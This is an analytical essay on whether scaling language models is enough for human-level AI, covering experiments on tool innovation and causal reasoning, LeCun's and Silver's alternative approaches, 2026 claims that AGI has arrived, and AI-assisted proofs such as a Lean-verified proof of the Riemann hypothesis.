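LLMs start with a large part of what human culture has written down. On one view, this lets AI skip most of the time that biological and cultural evolution took, since it doesn't have to rediscover farming or calculus. Premise 2 would then be misleading, because today's systems draw on 5,000 years of writing as well as 70 years of AI research.

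Children benefit from biological and cultural evolution without repeating either, so there's nothing suspicious about a machine doing the same. But the machine inherits only what people recorded, and much practical skill passes from person to person without anyone writing it down. Culture also wouldn't have accumulated if people had only copied each other, so a system that matches human intelligence should also be able to add something new.

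The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that LLMs can do this. She and the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that we shouldn't think of LLMs as intelligent agents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik et al., 2025) compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them understands the whole economy. Similarly, an LLM sums up what millions of people have written and lets others use it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote.

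Farrell and colleagues argue that agents perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs and choose new goals. LLMs, they say, "simply sample and generate text and images" and have no conception of truth. They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have an agent's abilities, but they say that scaling won't give them to LLMs. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper, likewise says that treating large models as agents in the making is a category error.

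This describes a pretrained LLM better than it describes the systems of 2026. Reinforcement learning can reward answers unlike anything people have written, and coding agents change their approach when a program fails. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) themselves wrote that reinforcement learning systems can do something like seeking the truth, because they act on the world and learn from the results. They contrasted such systems with typical LLMs, but developers have since combined the two. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a system trained on maths problems with known answers acts on only a very small part of the world.

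Their comparison of LLMs with print and markets is useful for thinking about how LLMs affect society. But we can't infer from it how capable an LLM can become, because the same system could both pass on culture and produce new ideas, so experiments are a better guide to capability.

### Finding new uses for tools

Yiu and colleagues tested the difference between imitation and innovation with everyday objects. In one problem, participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People associate the ruler most with a compass, but the teapot works because you can trace around it. In the imitation version, participants instead chose which object goes best with a compass, and the ruler was correct.

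They gave both versions to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. The children saw animations, while the models got text. The models did well at imitation but worse than the children at innovation. GPT-4 came closest, at 76%. Claude scored 58%, and an older OpenAI model scored 9%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language might not be enough for this kind of innovation.

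In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) tested the same idea with newer models and 20 new problems. They added a second misleading object to each problem, and in one version they offered nine objects instead of four. They also tried asking the models to assess each object separately before choosing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | People | Best model |
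|---|---|---|
| Yiu: which objects go together | children 88.4, adults 84.9 | GPT-4: 83.3 |
| Yiu: new use, three objects | children 85.2, adults 95.7 | GPT-4: 75.9 |
| Gjerde: new use, four objects | adults 88.2 | GPT-4o, assessing each object: 86.0 |
| Gjerde: new use, four pictures | adults 85.3 | GPT-4o: 83.3 |
| Gjerde: new use, nine objects | adults 79.1 | GPT-4o: 71.0 |

When GPT-4o was given four objects and assessed each one, its performance did not differ statistically from that of adults. Individual answers show the improvement over older models. GPT-3.5 never chose a wig to sweep the floor, on the grounds that a wig is "a hair accessory and not a cleaning tool", whereas GPT-4o chose it every time and compared its strands to bristles. GPT-4o also noted that a swimming cap, which keeps water out, can keep water in if you turn it upside down.

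One failure suggests that experience with objects still matters. Asked to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, 80% of people chose a ruler. GPT-4o usually rejected the ruler as not sharp enough and chose a peeler. A ruler isn't sharp enough for most foods, but its thin, hard edge will cut a cucumber. People may know this from handling soft food, and few would have written it down.

These results count against the view that LLMs can only repeat familiar associations. They also support scaling in the broad sense, because GPT-4o nearly closed the gap without a body or a childhood. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the improvement came from scale. The test is also easier than real invention, since the experimenters had already found an object that works and the model only had to recognise it.

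The 14,000 problems in *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) require a model to name the object to use, the relevant part of it and the physical property that makes it work. For example, a key can open a taped box because its tip is rigid and sharp. The ten models tested often chose a plausible object, but their scores fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part and mechanism. Gains from increasing model size soon levelled off, and the GPT-5 models found fewer new uses than Qwen3-32B, a much cheaper open model. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) also describes this kind of reasoning as a challenge for models that work from images.

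This is better evidence than the earlier tests provided that scale alone may not produce practical inventiveness. But Qian and colleagues used language models to help build the problems and answers, working backwards from a list of objects and their uses. A model could lose marks for a workable idea that wasn't on the list.

### Working out how a strange machine works

Gopnik's group has also compared children and models on cause and effect. Their "blicket detector" is a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes any one blicket is enough, and sometimes the machine needs a combination. Nobody can look up the answer, because the machine and the word are invented. *Imitation versus Innovation*, a preprint of Yiu and colleagues' 2023 paper, reported that four-year-olds worked out the rules by trying things, while LLMs struggled even when given the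 children's results in words.

Newer models do much better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six models a similar machine with four objects. With 16 possible sets of active objects and two possible rules, there are 32 hypotheses. A test that rules out half of the remaining hypotheses provides one bit of information, so five such tests would be enough to identify the correct one.

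When the machine needed two objects together, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 attempts (92%), while 34 of 51 adults (67%) did so. In successful attempts, GPT-5 used about 10 tests and the adults about 11, though the six best adults needed 8.5. The other models did worse than the average adult, and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model succeeded once in 24 attempts.

The comparison leaves out children, who may be harder to match than adults. In earlier studies, preschoolers were better than adults at noticing that a machine needed a combination of objects to work. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language-model agents shared the adults' bias towards rules where any one object is enough. GPT-5 seems largely free of that bias, at least with four objects and two possible rules.

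Samiei and colleagues also found that people learn much more from their own experiments than from watching someone else's. For the combination rule, 69% of adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who saw the same tests and results. This fits Gopnik's view that a learner needs contact with the world as well as other people's records of it. Pretraining gives a model only the records, but GPT-5 could run its own tests in this experiment and used them well.

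## Companies founded on the view that scaling is not enough

Several prominent researchers share Gopnik's doubts about LLMs and have left large AI companies to found their own. Each is betting that LLMs lack something more computation won't provide. Transformer's July 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the main alternatives as world models, pure reinforcement learning and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or programs. It also finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The case for these companies therefore depends on whether their methods can do something larger LLMs can't.

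### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which launched in Paris in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. French Tech Journal reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation. LeCun thinks LLMs lack a world model, an internal way of predicting what each possible action would lead to. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covers a July talk in which he explained why he considers LLMs a dead end.

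A model that predicts every pixel of a video has to guess many details that nobody could predict. When a car passes a tree, we can tell roughly where the car will be in a second, but not how each leaf will move. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the scene instead. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video:

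1. An encoder network turns the visible parts of a video into lists of numbers, called a representation.
2. A predictor network uses them to guess the representation of the parts that the researchers have hidden.
3. A second encoder sees the whole video and produces the correct representation of the hidden parts.
4. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make the guess closer to the correct representation.

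If an encoder gave every video the same numbers, the predictions would be perfect but useless, a failure called collapse. To prevent this, the team made the second encoder a slow-moving average of the first instead of training it directly.

The team then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how a robot's actions would change the scene. To make the robot move a cup, a person gives it a picture of the desired result. The robot's software predicts the outcomes of many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted representation is closest to the picture's. The robot carries out the first action, and the software repeats the process with a new camera image. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way without training data from those laboratories, although people had to supply pictures of intermediate steps.

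V-JEPA 2 used very little robot data (62 hours), but it also trained on a million hours of video. By LeCun's count, that is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so V-JEPA 2 doesn't show that a machine can learn about the world as efficiently as a child.

### Planning more than a few steps ahead

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested how far ahead such models can plan, using V-JEPA 2 and four other encoders. When the models predicted five steps ahead, they could reliably pick out good actions only for targets five to ten steps away, but the tasks took an expert 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't extend this range.

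When the team replaced the world model with the simulator, which gave the planner perfect predictions, success still fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away. The planner ranks actions higher if they bring the scene closer to the goal, but a robot may have to move its gripper away from the goal to pick something up. For distant goals, the world model succeeded 30% of the time with five-step planning and 76% when an expert demonstration supplied nearby subgoals.

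In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) had the model produce its own subgoals. The team, which includes LeCun and others at AMI, stacked several JEPAs so that each predicts further ahead than the one below. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The top level keeps track of the robot's position but drops most of the detail about its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. This level plans a route, the level below plans how to reach the first point on it, and the bottom level chooses the leg movements. Using three levels instead of one raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation spent on planning.

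The gains were smaller in other simulations, and the three-level model did badly at pushing a block, probably because it had too little training data. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a similar method, controlling a real robot arm and given only a picture of the final result, moved a cup successfully in 70% of attempts and a box in 60%. Those tests covered only ten combinations of starting point and goal.

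*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained a JEPA to propose actions as well as predict their results. It raised the success rate on tasks involving contact with objects from 28.6% to 89.7%, and on long tasks from 10.9% to 46.2%. Like H-JEPA's gains, these are improvements over earlier JEPAs, so they show that the method is getting better but not that it beats LLMs.

JEPAs also tend to predict an average of the possible outcomes. HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* describes a remedy by Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun, using the example of a boat on a river with a hidden current. If the boat steers left and ends up two metres further downstream than the model predicted, the system adds the same two metres to its prediction for steering right. This works over short periods, when the effects of steering and the current add together.

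### World models need scale too

Meta has continued to work on JEPAs since LeCun left. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,000 hours of robot video. Prediction error fell along a smooth curve as computation increased, much as it does for LLMs. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target with less than about 10²² FLOP of training, roughly a thirtieth of what GPT-3's pretraining used. LeCun's approach is therefore an alternative to language models rather than to scaling. The fitted curve also suggests that RoboJEPA can improve little further with its current data and training method.

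The team used a real robot arm to compare its largest models with two vision-language-action models, which extend language-model technology to images and robot movements. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | text | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π0.5 | text | 5 | 0 | 53 |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | picture | 60 | 30 | 21 |
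| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | picture | 67 | 50 | 27 |

RoboJEPA did better at the two simpler tasks and worse at the hardest one. Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the results directly, because the models received their goals in different forms. The word "lift" was also rare in the robot data used to train the text-driven models, which may explain their poor results on the lifting task.

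AMI had announced no product, model or benchmark result by mid-November 2026, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Its leaders don't expect to sell anything for about five years. Research papers by its staff are the best available evidence of its progress.

### Silver's "superlearner"

David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. By April the company had raised $1.1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). Silver thinks LLMs lack experience of their own, and that a system trained on human text will struggle to get beyond what people already know. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of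 Sequoia, one of the company's investors, describe a system that would learn without pre-training or imitation, using the consequences of its own actions to learn everything from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs.

Silver's best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. The original AlphaGo had studied human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules:

1. A neural network looked at the board and estimated which moves were promising and who would win.
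2. A search program used those estimates to explore possible continuations and choose a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program played whole games against itself this way.
4. Training adjusted the network to match the search program's choices and the final results.

A better network improved the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the 2016 version by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero then used the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi.

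In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Richard Sutton propose extending this approach to the real world. They want systems to keep learning for years, with rewards based on measurable results instead of people's opinions of their answers. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. Silver and Sutton also argue that imitation passes on human mistakes. A system trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might have reasoned in terms of Newton's physics, and it would have needed experiments to discover where that physics was wrong.

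But Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and nobody has an equivalent for running a company or treating a disease. A superlearner would also have to do without the human writing that LLMs learn from, or learn to get that knowledge from people. AlphaProof, a mathematics system that Silver and Sutton use as an example, started from a pretrained language model and about 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million more through practice. Its success is good evidence that AI can learn from experience, but not that it can do without human data.

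Ineffable's announcements describe its aims but report no results from a superlearner. NVIDIA is working with the company on computing infrastructure and says that such agents "convert computation into new knowledge". Silver, like LeCun, plans to scale up a different method.

### Chollet's program search

François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea to combine neural networks with program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that fits a set of examples. Chollet thinks that LLMs recognise patterns well but cannot reliably build new procedures from pieces they have learned. According to Turing Post, he thinks the two methods complement each other because a neural network can narrow the search for a program.

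Suppose a grid puzzle allows 50 basic operations, such as finding an object or moving it down, and the solution takes eight of them. There are about 39 trillion possible sequences (50⁸). If a neural network suggests only three plausible operations at each step, the number falls to 6,561 (3⁸). The software can then run each sequence as a program on the puzzle's examples and keep one that gets them all right. A correct program works on new grids too, even if there were only three examples.

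Someone usually has to choose the basic operations, and a set that suits grid puzzles may be useless elsewhere. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limitation with a system that learns its own programming language. Bonnet worked on it at Ndea. The system guesses a program, then improves the guess in small steps, much as training improves a neural network. On tasks that required new combinations of familiar operations, the researchers found that it did better than systems that learned from examples in their input and systems that trained briefly on the examples. The paper tests a learning method, so we can't tell from it whether the system could compete with a leading LLM.

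LLM developers already use a form of program search in coding agents, which rewrite programs that fail. *ReaComp* (Naik, 2026) turned LLMs' written reasoning into reusable programs that solved many tasks directly and helped the models with hard ones. Reasoning models have also come close to perfect scores on all three of Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, which weakens the case that they need a separate search system.

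### Sutskever and Altman on the end of an era

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

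Sutskever thinks the problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a competitive programming student who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks LLMs resemble the first, because developers train them on enormous numbers of similar problems.

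This would explain why a model can win a programming contest and still write code that a software project can't use. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is evidence against this explanation, though Astra may have practised on similar ones. Sutskever declined to describe his proposed solution in the interview, so outsiders can't judge whether it would work.

Sam Altman's call for new methods is more surprising, since he wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes a March 2026 talk in which Altman bet that there is "another new architecture to find". Altman expected it to be as big an advance as transformers were over LSTMs.

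Marcus treats this as an admission that scaling can't produce AGI. But in the words he quotes, Altman predicts a better architecture without claiming that AGI requires one. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with computation, so another architectural advance might make scaling more valuable. Still, if human-level AI turned out to depend on such an advance, scaling alone would not be enough.

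### Could LLM developers add the missing ingredients?

AI developers already use some of the methods these companies favor. Reasoning models learn from trial and error, as Silver recommends, though only after pretraining on human text. Google DeepMind builds world models of its own. FutureSearch reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical situations, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a robot simulation.

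Robotics companies are also using scale. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports that the company Generalist claims scaling laws hold for its robot models. General Intuition trains on video game recordings, which link players' actions to their consequences. It has raised more than $650 million in a year, according to ETN's Finnish report *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*.

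World models and language models may work best together. Alrasheed and colleagues had a vision-language-action model propose eight actions and a JEPA-based world model choose among them, which raised success from 65% to 77% across 16 tasks. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models and LLMs complementary, according to FutureSearch. French Tech Journal reports that LeCun and Marcus now say their criticisms were about a "pure LLM". If that is all they meant, a system combining an LLM with a world model could reach human level without disproving their claim that scaling in the narrow sense isn't enough, even if an established laboratory built it.

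AI might also help researchers find a missing ingredient, as Altman suggested in his talk. OpenAI's researchers said people still came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, so there is little evidence so far that AI can make such a discovery by itself.

### What would count as evidence

A convincing experiment would compare a new method with LLM-based systems of several sizes, on a test that neither side designed. The larger LLMs' scores would have to level off below the new method's, even with reinforcement learning and more time to reason. For example, a JEPA robot might learn household jobs that language-based robots still failed at after a hundredfold increase in training. A superlearner might make a scientific discovery that LLMs couldn't make with the same computation and experimental equipment.

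The closest published result is much narrower. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) measures how similarly text models and image models represent the same things. For example, if an image model represents photographs of a beach and a harbour as similar, a well-aligned text model should represent their captions as similar too. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM more than 600 times its size. Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored 0.118 to 0.130, so making the LLM larger helped only a little.

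The JEPA also did better than a model trained to predict the next token of the same text, which suggests the training method mattered as well as the data. But Qwen2.5 isn't a leading model in 2026, and the jump at 72 billion parameters leaves open whether a bigger LLM would catch up. Better alignment with an image model also doesn't show that the small JEPA can do any task Qwen can't.

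## The 2026 claims that human-level AI has arrived

The founders of these companies think LLMs lack something important, but several prominent people argued in 2026 that AI has already reached human level. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) made the most careful version of this argument. It was published in *Nature* in February, seven months before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and concluded that by reasonable standards the leading LLMs are already AGI. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, and his co-authors Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work on machine learning, linguistics, and the ethics and psychology of AI.

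### The argument in Nature

Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A generally intelligent system "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It needs breadth, meaning ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning that it does well in them.
2. People are generally intelligent, although nobody is perfect or masters every field. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine.
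3. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge their intelligence by what they say and do. We should judge machines the same way.
4. The leading LLMs do things that would easily convince us that a person was intelligent.

Chen and colleagues don't think any single test is decisive. They use three tiers of evidence, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where the article originated. The lowest is roughly the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, holding a conversation that passes for human. Another team at the university found in March 2025 that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The middle tier requires expert work, such as gold-medal performance at a mathematics olympiad and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think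 LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that we can't insist on the third because few people reach it.

The article answers ten objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a philosophy news site, quotes several of the answers.

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| LLMs have no model of the world | Having one only requires the ability to say what would happen if things were different |
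| They don't set their own goals | An oracle that speaks only when asked could still be intelligent |
| They have no body | We would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio |
| They make things up | People have false memories and often state them confidently |
| They need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year |

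The answer about world models uses a weaker standard than LeCun's. An LLM can predict that a glass is more likely to survive a fall onto carpet than onto concrete, but LeCun also requires a world model to be good enough for planning. The chess answer holds only if intelligence means level of skill. By Chollet's definition, the player who needed one year is more intelligent.

The answers also share a weakness. Each relies on the claim that a person could lack some ability and still be intelligent, which is often true. But the definition asks for almost all human cognitive tasks, and a system that lacks several abilities at once may fall well short of that. Daniel Story makes the related point in the Daily Nous discussion that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then call it human-centred bias when critics ask for something humans can do, such as controlling a body. *Turing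 cycles* (2026), a blog reply, similarly objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

### Is behaviour enough?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin challenged the third step with an old thought experiment. A large enough lookup table could contain a good answer to every possible question, but nobody would call it intelligent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table that covered every text of 1,000 tokens would need about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ entries, so nobody could build it. Maudlin thinks the size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that something can give good answers without being intelligent.

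That refutes a definition of intelligence as giving good answers, but Chen and colleagues use good answers as evidence of intelligence. The table is impossible, so any real machine that answers well must be doing something cleverer than looking things up. Maudlin's other example is harder to dismiss. We can recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but we would look more closely if we knew many people had worked hard to make imitation fruit. Developers train LLMs on human writing, so a humanlike answer is weaker evidence of intelligence from an LLM than from a person. This is a good reason to rely on tests that imitation can't pass, such as unfamiliar problems.

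*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply in *Nature*, argues that we can already explain everything LLMs do without appealing to intelligence, because engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci would accept that a system is AGI only if there were evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour. No machine could meet this standard, because every machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would imply that people aren't intelligent either. Knowing how engineers trained a model also isn't the same as knowing what it learned, and Bergen says that nobody understands in detail how LLMs' abilities emerged.

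A third reply, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, relies more on experiments. It describes a study in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings. This is a practical weakness for users who act on such ratings, whatever their view of the nature of intelligence.

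Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that LLMs are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. These empirical claims can go out of date. The news study dates from 2025, and models have since learned unfamiliar games and completed tasks that take people a working week. But METR found that models are still poor at work requiring judgment, which suggests that the criticism remains partly right.

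### What people claimed about Astra

In September, at a briefing about GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He guessed that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model. A few days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, so Brockman's and Huang's claims deserve little weight without supporting evidence.

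The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition or named a test. The society, which has a conference and journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests researchers have proposed since Turing. For Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's own results come mostly from tasks that software can score. It got 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, and, with the help of tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Some older proposals require a robot, such as the coffee test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee.

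Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The two would treat success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Some of the tasks resemble Marcus's five earlier tests, including those on films and mathematical proofs, and another is to learn almost any new video game within hours. Astra has probably come close on the proofs and the games. But the list also includes writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Almost everyone would fail those, so failing them can't show that Astra is below the level of an ordinary adult.

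Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects the opposite kind of failure. He is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is easy to test, and he may well be right, given how uneven AI systems' abilities are. But Chen and colleagues would reply that humans are generally intelligent even though an octopus can do things we can't. Walsh and Huang could therefore agree about every result and still disagree about whether to call Astra AGI.

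Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who wrote *Jagged Intelligence* for The Yale Review, also doubts that test scores mean the same thing for machines as for people. In a 2023 article in *Science*, she warned that a model may have seen the questions in training or may find a shortcut that the test's designers missed. Secret tests such as ARC-AGI-3 solve much of the first problem, but models could still find shortcuts in office benchmarks like those on which OpenAI reports Astra's scores.

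The linguist Emily Bender has a more basic objection. In 2021 she, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called LLMs "stochastic parrots" because they combine words according to statistics about how people have used them, with no reference to meaning. In an earlier paper, Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two islanders. It fools them until one asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, something the octopus has never encountered. Taken as a prediction that LLMs will fail at new problems, the argument has held up badly. Astra had no text about the private ARC-AGI-3 games and learned most of them in fewer moves than people. Someone could still argue that Astra doesn't understand what it is doing, but test scores can't settle that question.

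### Mathematics as evidence

Mathematics is a better test of the parrot theory than conversation, because a model can't copy the proof of an unsolved problem from its training data. AI has also improved most in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected version with 43 problems, and later solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. However, OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. The test also requires only the right answer, not a proof.

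Unsolved problems avoid both difficulties. AI systems contributed to a remarkable series of results in the second half of 2026.

| Month | Claimed result | AI used | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 | Several independent mathematicians |
| August | A new theorem related to the Riemann hypothesis | Research version of Claude | Anthropic's own mathematicians, plus a computer check |
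| September | Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force | Unreleased OpenAI model | Still awaiting independent scrutiny on 10 September |
| October | 722 manuscripts on many problems | Unreleased OpenAI model | Computer-checkable proofs for many, but not all |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased version of Claude | Many independent computer checks |
| November | Navier–Stokes equations, with no outside force | Not specified | Incomplete, because part of the evidence was unpublished |

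The Jacobian entry comes from Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The October manuscripts are the hardest to assess. OpenAI warned that those without a computer-checked proof could contain errors, and in November Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted that confirming the results could take time.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed. A stronger internal model, not Astra, produced OpenAI's proposed solution, and Astra helped put it into a checkable form. People had also done much of the groundwork. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been developing the basic approach for several years. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster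 and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, using AI from both Anthropic and OpenAI, when they learned that an OpenAI team was taking a similar approach. They published their own results on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Their later paper, which removes the outside force, depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

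### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The November proof is the strongest of these results. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If Riemann was right, a standard formula for the number of primes below x is wrong by less than √x × ln(x) / (8π) for any x above about 2,700. For x equal to a trillion, the error would be at most about 1.1 million in a count of about 37.6 billion primes. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already shown that the real parts lie within 3/8 of 1/2.

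Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. Such a proof can still mislead people. It might prove a slightly different statement, rely on a hidden assumption or exploit a bug in the checker. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explained how volunteers had ruled these out:

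1. They confirmed that the theorem is exactly the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics that experts had already vetted. Two separate programs made the comparison.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted that file. Two of the checkers come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false result.

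Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published his own checks of the proof. He found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), so the result is about as certain as computer checking can make it. The verified proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions known as Dirichlet L-functions.

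The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predate AI and the institute hadn't decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The delay is about the prize and doesn't indicate an error in the proof.

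### How much did Alpöge contribute?

Alpöge's own account gives both him and Claude a large share of the credit for the proof, though many people on social media credited AI alone. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method uses a kind of calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge thought of replacing the calculus with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million needs a chain of about 1,000. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

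Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge also admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He could hardly say this if Claude had merely filled in the details of his plan. But we have only his account of who did what, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in it.

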